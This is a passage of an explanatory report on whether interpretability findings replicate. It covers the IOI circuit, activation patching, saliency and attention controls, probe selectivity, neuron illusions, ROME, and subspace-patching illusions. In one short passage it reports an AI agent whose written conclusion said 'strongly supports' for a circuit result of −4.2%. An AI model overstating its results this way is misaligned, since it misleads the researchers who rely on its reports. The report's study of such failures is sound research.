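# Replication as a Late Check on AI-Assisted Interpretability Research

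## What interpretability claims say and what it takes to reproduce them

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers design a training process that adjusts the parameters until the program does well on examples, rather than setting them by hand, so nobody decides how the resulting program works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do or to achieve some other practical goal.

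Interpretability claims are hard to check. One check is replication, in which other researchers, or lately AI agents, test a claim again, usually months or years after publication. Meanwhile, AI does more and more of the research, so claims arrive faster than before, and only replication can settle whether they are as good as earlier ones. What a replication can establish depends on what the original claim asserted.

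### A sentence and a small model

GPT-2 small is a language model with about 124 million parameters, tiny by present standards. A language model reads text and scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They chose it partly because a simple rule solves it: find the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

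A token's logit is the raw score the model gives it. The usual measure on IOI is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this equals the log-odds between the two names, so a difference of zero means they are equally probable. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

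The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one word's position to another's. At every position, the heads read from and add to a running list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. A component's activations are the numbers it produces for a given sentence. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input.

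### Circuits, features and probes

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John". Name mover heads copy whichever name they still attend to, which is now "Mary". The remaining classes assist, act as backups, or make the right answer less likely. The proposal claims both which heads matter and what each of them does, and either claim can be false even if the other is true.

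To test which heads matter, researchers use ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and seeing what the model loses. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output, so Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. When they did this to everything outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's performance.

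The 87% is a measurement of faithfulness, which means how far an explanation matches the computation the model really performs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N the whole network, C the circuit alone, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the network, and 0 means it recovers nothing. A circuit can score well and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tried a cruder circuit without the backup heads, and it came within 0.1 of the whole model, closer than their full circuit. Further ablations showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, because the model kept working under ablations that broke the circuit.

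A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that, on a given interpretation, stands for one recognisable concept. In GPT-2 small, a direction is a pattern across the 768 numbers in an activation vector, and it can be present more or less strongly in any given sentence. Single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has a dictionary of 24,576 features. Calling one of them the "cryptographic keys" feature is a claim about when it is active, not about what the model does with it.

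Probes support an even weaker claim. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether it can read particular information from them. For IOI, researchers could collect activations at the last word of a thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether the repeated name came first or second, and train the probe to predict the label. Success on new sentences would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

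### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching goes after the causal question directly. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs. With round numbers invented for illustration, a patch on IOI goes like this:

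1. Clean run. The model reads the original sentence and "Mary" leads by 3.5. The experimenter saves the output of every head.
2. Corrupted run. The second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John". The score of "Mary" minus that of "John" is −3.5.
3. Patched run. The model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites one head's output with the value from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes. The difference moves from −3.5 to −1.4.

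The patch has recovered 2.1 of the 7 points separating the two runs, which gives a score of 0.3 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. Repeating this for all 144 heads shows which ones matter.

The two sentences share their grammar, names and shop, so the patch traces only the difference between them, which is who occurs twice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways of altering an IOI sentence, each of which traces a different property. They also stress that the direction of the patch matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when two components can do the same job, because breaking either one alone changes little. GPT-2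 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Reading the source code can settle a dispute about how an ordinary program works, but a trained network has nothing comparable to read. A known correct answer exists only where researchers built the mechanism in themselves, by setting the parameters by hand, compiling a known program into them, or forcing a chosen structure during training. Mueller and colleagues took the last approach, training a model to contain a known IOI circuit so that they could score discovery methods against it. Finding the planted circuit is some reason to trust a method, but it doesn't establish that the circuit the method reports in GPT-2 small is correct. Researchers can test that only indirectly,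 by checking whether the explanation predicts what happens on a new sentence or after they remove a part.

Without known correct answers to check against, a fluent explanation can stand for a long time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, provide a useful example because they wrote down their explanation, which was wrong, before testing it. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI sentences and looked for SAE features that were more active when it failed. One feature was about 56 times stronger on failures. In a public catalogue, a language model had labelled it as references to cryptographic keys, with an average label score of 96 out of 100. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the sentences in which the object handed over was "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the others. It therefore seemed that the word triggered the security sense of "key", which interfered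 with finding the right name.

Then they removed the feature. If it had caused the failures, accuracy on the keys sentences should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they regenerated the sentences with five random seeds, the model still failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of "the keys" sentences, though this feature ranked first in only one of the five sets. The behaviour was real, but the feature behind the explanation was responding to a word. Removing it at one layer rules out the version of the explanation that its label suggested. Other versions remain possible because nine other features separated failures from successes almost as sharply.

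Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The keys story would have been taken for a conclusion if the research had ended with the correlation.

### Four ways to repeat a result

People use "reproduce" to mean several things. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) sorts these meanings by whether the data and the analysis stay the same, and WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, on a 2026 study of the social and behavioural sciences, makes similar distinctions. The terms vary from field to field, so it helps to define them.

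Re-execution means running the original code and data again to see whether they produce the reported numbers. It is the least demanding exercise, but some results still fail it. The Center for Open Science reported in 2026 that its SCORE project precisely reproduced about half of the social and behavioural claims it evaluated this way, and roughly three quarters at least approximately. Wang and colleagues published their code, so anyone can try to recover the 87%. Recovering it would not show whether the figure depends on choices they happened to make.

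A robustness check tests this by repeating the analysis on the same model with other defensible settings, seeds or metrics. Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI sentences in two ways, by swapping the repeated name and by adding random noise to the model's representation of it. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, swapping identified one of the three name mover heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise identified none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads. Every head that either method identified was in the published circuit, which is evidence for the circuit. But someone who had run only the noise version would have missed the name movers, which write the answer. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes current circuit discovery methods as lacking robustness and offers a procedure whose circuit provably stays the same when the example set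 changes by no more than a fixed number of edits.

Even a model's measured accuracy on the behaviour to be explained depends on the scoring. GPT-2 small gets IOI right 99.3% of the time when the scoring compares only the two names. When the word it produces must be the correct name, its accuracy is 92% in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and 79.7% on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sentences, though the sentences also differ.

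Replication is an independent test of the same claim with new code, data or models. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) generated new sentences in the original format and found that the circuit kept 89.5% of the model's logit difference. This is close to the original 87%, so the claim passed this test.

Nainani and colleagues then ran a generalisation test, which checks whether a claim holds for inputs, models or tasks the original study did not cover. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the part where John hands over the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the rule eliminates both and gives no answer, yet GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. The circuit alone also outperforms the whole model, with a faithfulness of 1.285, and of 2.586 when "Mary" occurs three times. These scores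 count against the explanation because the circuit is supposed to match the model's behaviour. Nainani and colleagues traced the high scores to the ablation, which had cut the paths through which the repeated "Mary" would have caused confusion.

Wang and colleagues had tried sentences of this kind. The model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, which they correctly presented as a weakness that knowledge of the circuit had helped them find. But a model that followed only the rule would have had to guess, and this one was right 77% of the time.

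A re-examination can confirm, narrow, reinterpret or refute a claim. A claim is confirmed when the new test gives the original result within the original scope, as it did for the circuit's score on sentences of the original format. It is narrowed when it holds for fewer inputs or models than its wording implied, or with a smaller effect. For example, the three-step rule explains less of how GPT-2 small picks the name than it seemed to. A claim is reinterpreted when the measurement stands but its meaning changes, as with the link between the keys feature and failure, since the feature marks a word in the sentence. It is refuted when the asserted effect is absent, as with the claim that this feature was causing the failures. Each claim gets its own verdict, so one paper can receive several. Whether a claim is narrowed or refuted depends on how much it originally asserted. A claim limited to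 one model and one set of sentence templates is unlikely to be either, but it also gives the reader little information.

### The same finding in another model

Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and head number. Head 9.9, a name mover, is head 9 in layer 9. That label has no particular meaning in another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers need another way to decide whether they have found the same thing there. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) separates five axes along which two mechanisms can correspond. They apply to name movers as follows.

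| Axis | What one would assert about the other model |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some heads copy the name that should come next |
| Positional | Those heads sit at a similar depth, for instance in the last quarter of the layers |
| Developmental | They form after a similar amount of training text |
| Relational | They take their direction from heads that act like S-inhibition heads |
| Configurational | Their parameters occupy a similar region of the space of possible parameters |

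Trott tested two of the axes on a simpler case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, each trained with nine random seeds (the same design and data, but different starting parameters). The heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average within a size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location varied much more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A claim about when these heads form would therefore replicate, but a claim about where they form often would not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the functional axis, which Trott regards as the minimal standard, remains untested.

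The evidence for IOI from other models is limited and mixed. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. In Pythia-160M, earlier work had labelled one IOI head a "previous token" head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked it on 150 ordinary text examples and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them, so whether it counts as the same kind of head depends on the threshold used.

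### How much of the work AI does

AI-assisted interpretability comes in three degrees. In the lightest, AI labels components. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a description, as it did for "cryptographic keys", and humans decide how to use the description. In the middle degree, AI writes the code, but a researcher still chooses the experiments and reads the results. The risk here is an ordinary bug, such as a patch at the wrong word position that runs without an error and returns a plausible number.

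At the highest degree of AI assistance, AI runs the study. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on the model Claude Opus 4.1 that proposed hypotheses about each head, designed experiments, and revised its view over 4.5 rounds on average. They graded it on whether it reached published explanations, including those of the IOI circuit. But when they asked Claude directly, without any experiments, it listed the circuit's heads and their roles from memory, so agreement between such an agent and the original paper is hardly an independent replication. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers scrambled its experimental results heavily enough. An agent's written conclusion can also contradict its own data. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent's IOI report that used the words "strongly supports" for a circuit performance of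 −4.2%.

AI's effect on the pace of research is usually expressed as a speedup multiplier, the rate of research output with AI divided by the rate without it. The multiplier depends on what counts as output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group publishes 10 claims a year without AI, of which 8 would survive re-examination, and 30 a year with AI, of which 15 would. The multiplier is 3 if we count published claims, but 15 divided by 8, or about 1.9, if we count surviving ones. Only the first figure is available at publication, because the second requires replications that take months or years. The AI-assisted claims are also the newest and have had the least time to be refuted, so an early comparison will overstate how well they hold up, even if it excludes those already refuted. Counting surviving claims could instead raise the multiplier, if AI also made researchers more careful and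 a larger share of their claims survived.

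## 2015 to 2021: saliency maps, attention and single neurons fail simple controls

Claims from early interpretability research are old enough that later studies have tested them. By the mid-2010s researchers were explaining neural networks with heatmaps over images, attention weights over words, probes, and the examples that most strongly activated a single neuron. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested each kind of explanation with a control, a deliberately uninformative case in which a real explanation should change or disappear. The explanations often stayed the same.

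### Saliency maps on scrambled networks

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that is supposed to show which pixels mattered to a trained classifier's decision. The simplest kind, in use by 2013, shows the gradient, which is how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers proposed cleaner ones. Guided backpropagation (2014) sets negative values to zero as the gradient travels back through the network. GradCAM (2016) works from the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

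In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (October 2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and drew its saliency maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises a bird should change. They randomised Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, in 17 steps, starting from the output end, and compared the map from each step with the original. In a second test, on smaller networks, they shuffled the training labels, trained the network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

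Gradients and GradCAM passed the weight test, since their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input had mixed results. The bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomized, but the signs, which mark pixels as counting for or against the class, lost their correlation with the original almost immediately. Anyone judging by eye would have missed that loss of correlation, because these methods multiply the gradient by the image, and the image shows through even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces images very similar to those of guided backpropagation.

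Passing the test is weak evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Failing it isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, there is little besides the bird to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. The 2018 result therefore shows that a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph is poor evidence of what the network learned, but in other settings the method's maps can depend on what the network learned.

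The weight test came almost four years after guided backpropagation, but there had been earlier warnings. Adebayo and colleagues cite related doubts from 2016 and a theoretical analysis from earlier in 2018 that concluded that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input.

### Attention as explanation

Many language systems of the mid-2010s used a recurrent network to process a text word by word, then took a weighted average of the results. The weights, called attention weights, add up to 1, with one for each word. The system computes them whenever it makes a prediction, and they are easy to read as a heatmap, so papers from 2015 onwards presented them as explanations of the system's predictions.

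*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, February 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, the correlation averaged 0.37 in a recurrent network. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that handled each word separately before averaging. They suspected that the recurrent network lowered the correlation, because by the time attention weighs a word's vector, that vector may also carry information from every other word in the text.

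"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether changing a model's attention weights would change its output. It first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text, and often found little change. It then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the constructed ones emphasised "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them strongly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words did change the prediction.

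These experiments show that more than one heatmap can be compatible with the same prediction. They don't show that the original weights are arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth and that the network might never produce the alternative weights itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied six months later in *Attention is not not Explanation* (August 2019). They accepted the correlation results but objected to the search, because Jain and Wallace had overridden the weights separately for each text, detaching them from the part of the network that computes them. An average film review has 179 words, which leaves 179 adjustable numbers to produce one output, so it is unsurprising that many combinations work. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four alternative tests. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

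| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Give every word equal weight | F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records | Where attention adds almost nothing, tampering with it is uninformative |
| Retrain with eight random seeds | Weights were stable on short film-review sentences but erratic on records without diabetes | Some variation arises without any adversary |
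| Put the weights into a simple network that sees each word alone | F1 on film reviews was 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original ones | The original weights carry information about which words matter |
| Train a whole network to predict the same but attend differently | F1 on film reviews was 0.905, with attention close to the maximum possible distance from the original | Consistent alternatives exist, at least for some tasks |

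Wiegreffe and Pinter then put the trained adversary's weights into the simple network. The simple network's F1 on film reviews dropped to 0.700, well below its score with equal weights. The adversary's weights could support the same predictions in their own network, but they did poorly at identifying the important words. Anaemia records were the exception, with an F1 of 0.932 for the adversary's weights and 0.931 for the original ones.

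The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist and warned that this matters to anyone looking for one true account of a prediction. The remaining dispute was partly about the word "explanation". Alternative weights are a problem if an explanation has to be faithful, but not if it only has to be plausible, because several plausible accounts can be acceptable at once. There was also a technical disagreement about how much freedom the adversary should have. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary had to copy even the original network's mistakes, which pushes it towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same kind of adversary on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from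 another, and could not produce different attention. The evidence for consistent alternatives therefore comes from text classification, and it supports a narrower claim than the original, that attention weights are a clue to which words matter but not a unique record of why the system decided as it did.

### Probes that can learn nonsense

From about 2015, researchers trained probes to read parts of speech and other grammatical properties from a network's activations, and took high accuracy as evidence that the network represented grammar. But if a probe can identify the word behind an activation, it can memorise during training that "dog" is usually a noun, regardless of what the network represents about grammar.

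In September 2019 Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorise. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 that the real task uses. "Dog" might become an adverb, and it keeps that tag in every sentence. The network can't have learned these tags, since Hewitt and Liang made them up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. The useful quantity is then the difference:

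selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random-label task

They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, so its selectivity was the difference, 26.0. A larger probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on real parts of speech, but its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it did nearly as well on random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units kept accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6, whereas dropout, the usual precaution against overly powerful probes, reduced it to 4.1.

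The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and several earlier papers had also found the first layer better. But selectivity is higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present.

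Their control has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but must always have the same tag in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task would simply memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where ranking probes by selectivity is misleading. Its new type of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) built on Hewitt and Liang's code to offer an alternative that goes beyond accuracy and measures how compactly the labels can be encoded with the probe's help. Selectivity is best used as a warning about a probe's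 capacity.

By 2019, some probing researchers had been comparing trained networks with random ones for at least two years. Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, so researchers should not have quoted 97% without a comparison.

### Neurons with too many meanings

Another popular method was to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. By 2017, researchers had used it to find apparent object detectors in image networks and a much-cited "sentiment neuron" in a language model. This work led to two separate claims, that such neurons matter to the network and that they represent what their top examples suggest.

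Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (March 2018), tested whether they matter. They scored each unit's class selectivity, which is a different quantity from the selectivity of a probe:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then ablated units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was just 0.095. In networks for small photographs it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage.

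Ablation couldn't show whether networks need selective units, because other units may do the same job, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Later studies disagreed, and one found that removing selective units reduced accuracy on some classes and improved it on others. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (March 2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective. One network became over 2 percentage points more accurate. Another lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

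These image networks therefore didn't need class-selective neurons to perform well. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and say that such neurons damage performance, which fits the first network better than the second. The conclusion that the neurons are unnecessary also applies more to trained networks than to those still in training, because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating them did more harm early in training than later.

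In April 2021, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, examined what neurons mean in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

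Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets drawn at random, 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in BERT's activations. Neurons therefore looked no more meaningful than random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

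Much of the illusion arises because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the extreme end of almost any direction falls in a cluster with a common theme. Each dataset occupies its own region with its own clusters. Some patterns do extend beyond a single cluster. Within a single dataset, in roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets. A label drawn from one dataset may therefore describe the neuron accurately there but not in general.

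### Cheap controls that came late

The original researchers could have run most of these controls before publishing, by randomising the weights, shuffling the labels or testing on a second dataset. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter's whole study took roughly 250 training runs of 10 to 120 minutes, nearly all on one graphics card. Leavitt and Morcos's experiment is the exception, since it required a new training objective and 20 networks per setting. The controls more likely came late because the explanations already looked right. When a heatmap highlights the bird in a photo, it gives researchers little reason to randomise the network's weights, and by the time someone did, the methods were in wide use. Jain and Wallace's public code did much to speed up the reply on attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter thanked them for it.

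Control tasks are now the best established of these checks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the random-tag version to part-of-speech data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when patched in. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels within each position to create its controls, and all 50 of its main probes beat them.

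Weight randomisation is similarly established as a check on image explanations. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it among the ways to evaluate a method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs it on the method it introduces. These examples show that the checks are accepted practice in their own areas, but they don't show that every paper runs them.

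Testing a neuron's label on varied data is less settled. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) cites the BERT result and draws each neuron's examples from at least two kinds of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. The check researchers skip most often is repeating the analysis on a second network. According to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit analysis still studies one model, often at a single point in its training, so it usually lacks the comparison across seeds that Wiegreffe and Pinter made for attention in 2019. Researchers have also been slow to carry controls from one method to the next. Sparse autoencoders, for example, spread before researchers reported that these tools find plausible features in random networks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the field as adopting such remedies case by case, although several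 of them take no more computation than running the model once.

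## 2022 to 2024: circuits and located facts are re-examined

From 2022 onwards, researchers based many of their published claims on interventions. They patched activations, removed attention heads or rewrote parameters, and took the expected change in output as evidence that they had found the mechanism. This is better evidence than a heatmap that looks right, because it ties a component to what the model does. But an intervention can have the expected effect for an unexpected reason, and the size of the effect depends on how researchers carry it out. Both problems turned up in well-known results within about two years.

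### Where a language model keeps a fact

A GPT model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (February 2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where the model stores such facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to obscure the subject, "The Space Needle", then measured how much restoring each activation raised the probability of "Seattle".

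In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect ran through the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

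They tested this by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one feed-forward layer as a lookup table that turns a key vector (the subject) into a value vector (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the subject's key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

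Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a vector chosen so that W′k\* = v\*. This change disturbs the existing entries less than any other change that inserts the new entry.

In a test of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more likely than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was only 40.4%. The edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, which matched the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

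But the match was between averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, January 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, whereas editing methods usually changed layers 4 to 9. If an edit has to change the layer where the model stores a fact, edits to layer 6 should work best on facts that trace to layer 6. Instead, the correlation between tracing results and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

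The average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they scored edits on paraphrases or on similar subjects, and when they used a second dataset or GPT-2 XL. They also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. In the closest version, which forces the model to give the right answer from a noisy input, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation, a real but very small effect.

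Part of the original claim survived. Feed-forward layers do matter at the subject's last token, editing there works better on average than editing at another token, and ROME does change facts. Hase and colleagues refuted the use of tracing results to choose which layer to edit, and the use of a successful edit to confirm that the fact had been stored in that layer. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, so an edit to one can override what the others supply. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, but only for the middle layers.

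Researchers still use tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and chose to edit layers 3 to 10 partly because of them. It also edited the same 1,000 facts at eight different ranges of layers and compared the results, which gives more direct evidence than tracing about where to edit.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

In November 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how an intervention can succeed at a place the model doesn't normally use. Their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, concerns subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Researchers often use optimisation to find a direction whose patch changes the output as if a particular feature had changed. A direction found this way may not represent the feature.

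The illusion requires a disconnected direction, which varies with the feature but has no influence on the output, and a dormant direction, which can influence the output but hardly varies on ordinary text. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (d, c). The first, d, is 1 when the first name repeats and −1 when the second does, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use c, but it is 0 on every ordinary sentence. Sentence A gives (1, 0) and sentence B gives (−1, 0).

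1. Patching d from A into B gives (1, 0). The output stays the same because nothing reads d.
2. Patching c from A into B replaces 0 with 0, so nothing changes.
3. Patching along the diagonal, an equal mix of d and c, moves B to A's position on that diagonal. This adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 1).

Now c is 1, a value it never takes on ordinary sentences, and the output changes as if B had A's repeated name. The diagonal appears to carry the feature, though the model never used that direction. The search will favour such directions because it scores them only by their effect on the output. Larger subspaces don't avoid the problem, because the diagonal can be combined with directions that barely vary on the data to give a higher-dimensional subspace with the same false result.

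Makelov and colleagues found illusions of this kind in the IOI task and in factual recall. They connected these illusions to ROME, because a patch that works through a dormant direction implies that a rank-one edit with a similar effect exists. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not found them. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for IOI that passed the extra checks, at a place where earlier circuit analysis had led them to expect one.

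Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search method under criticism, replied in January 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers explanations that both sides would accept. They credited the examples with advancing the field, but attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They disputed how often a properly conducted search finds such a direction, and whether "illusion" is the right label when it does, but they did not dispute the arithmetic of the example. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but showing that the model normally uses that direction takes a further test, such as patching the disconnected and dormant parts separately.

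### The IOI circuit under other settings

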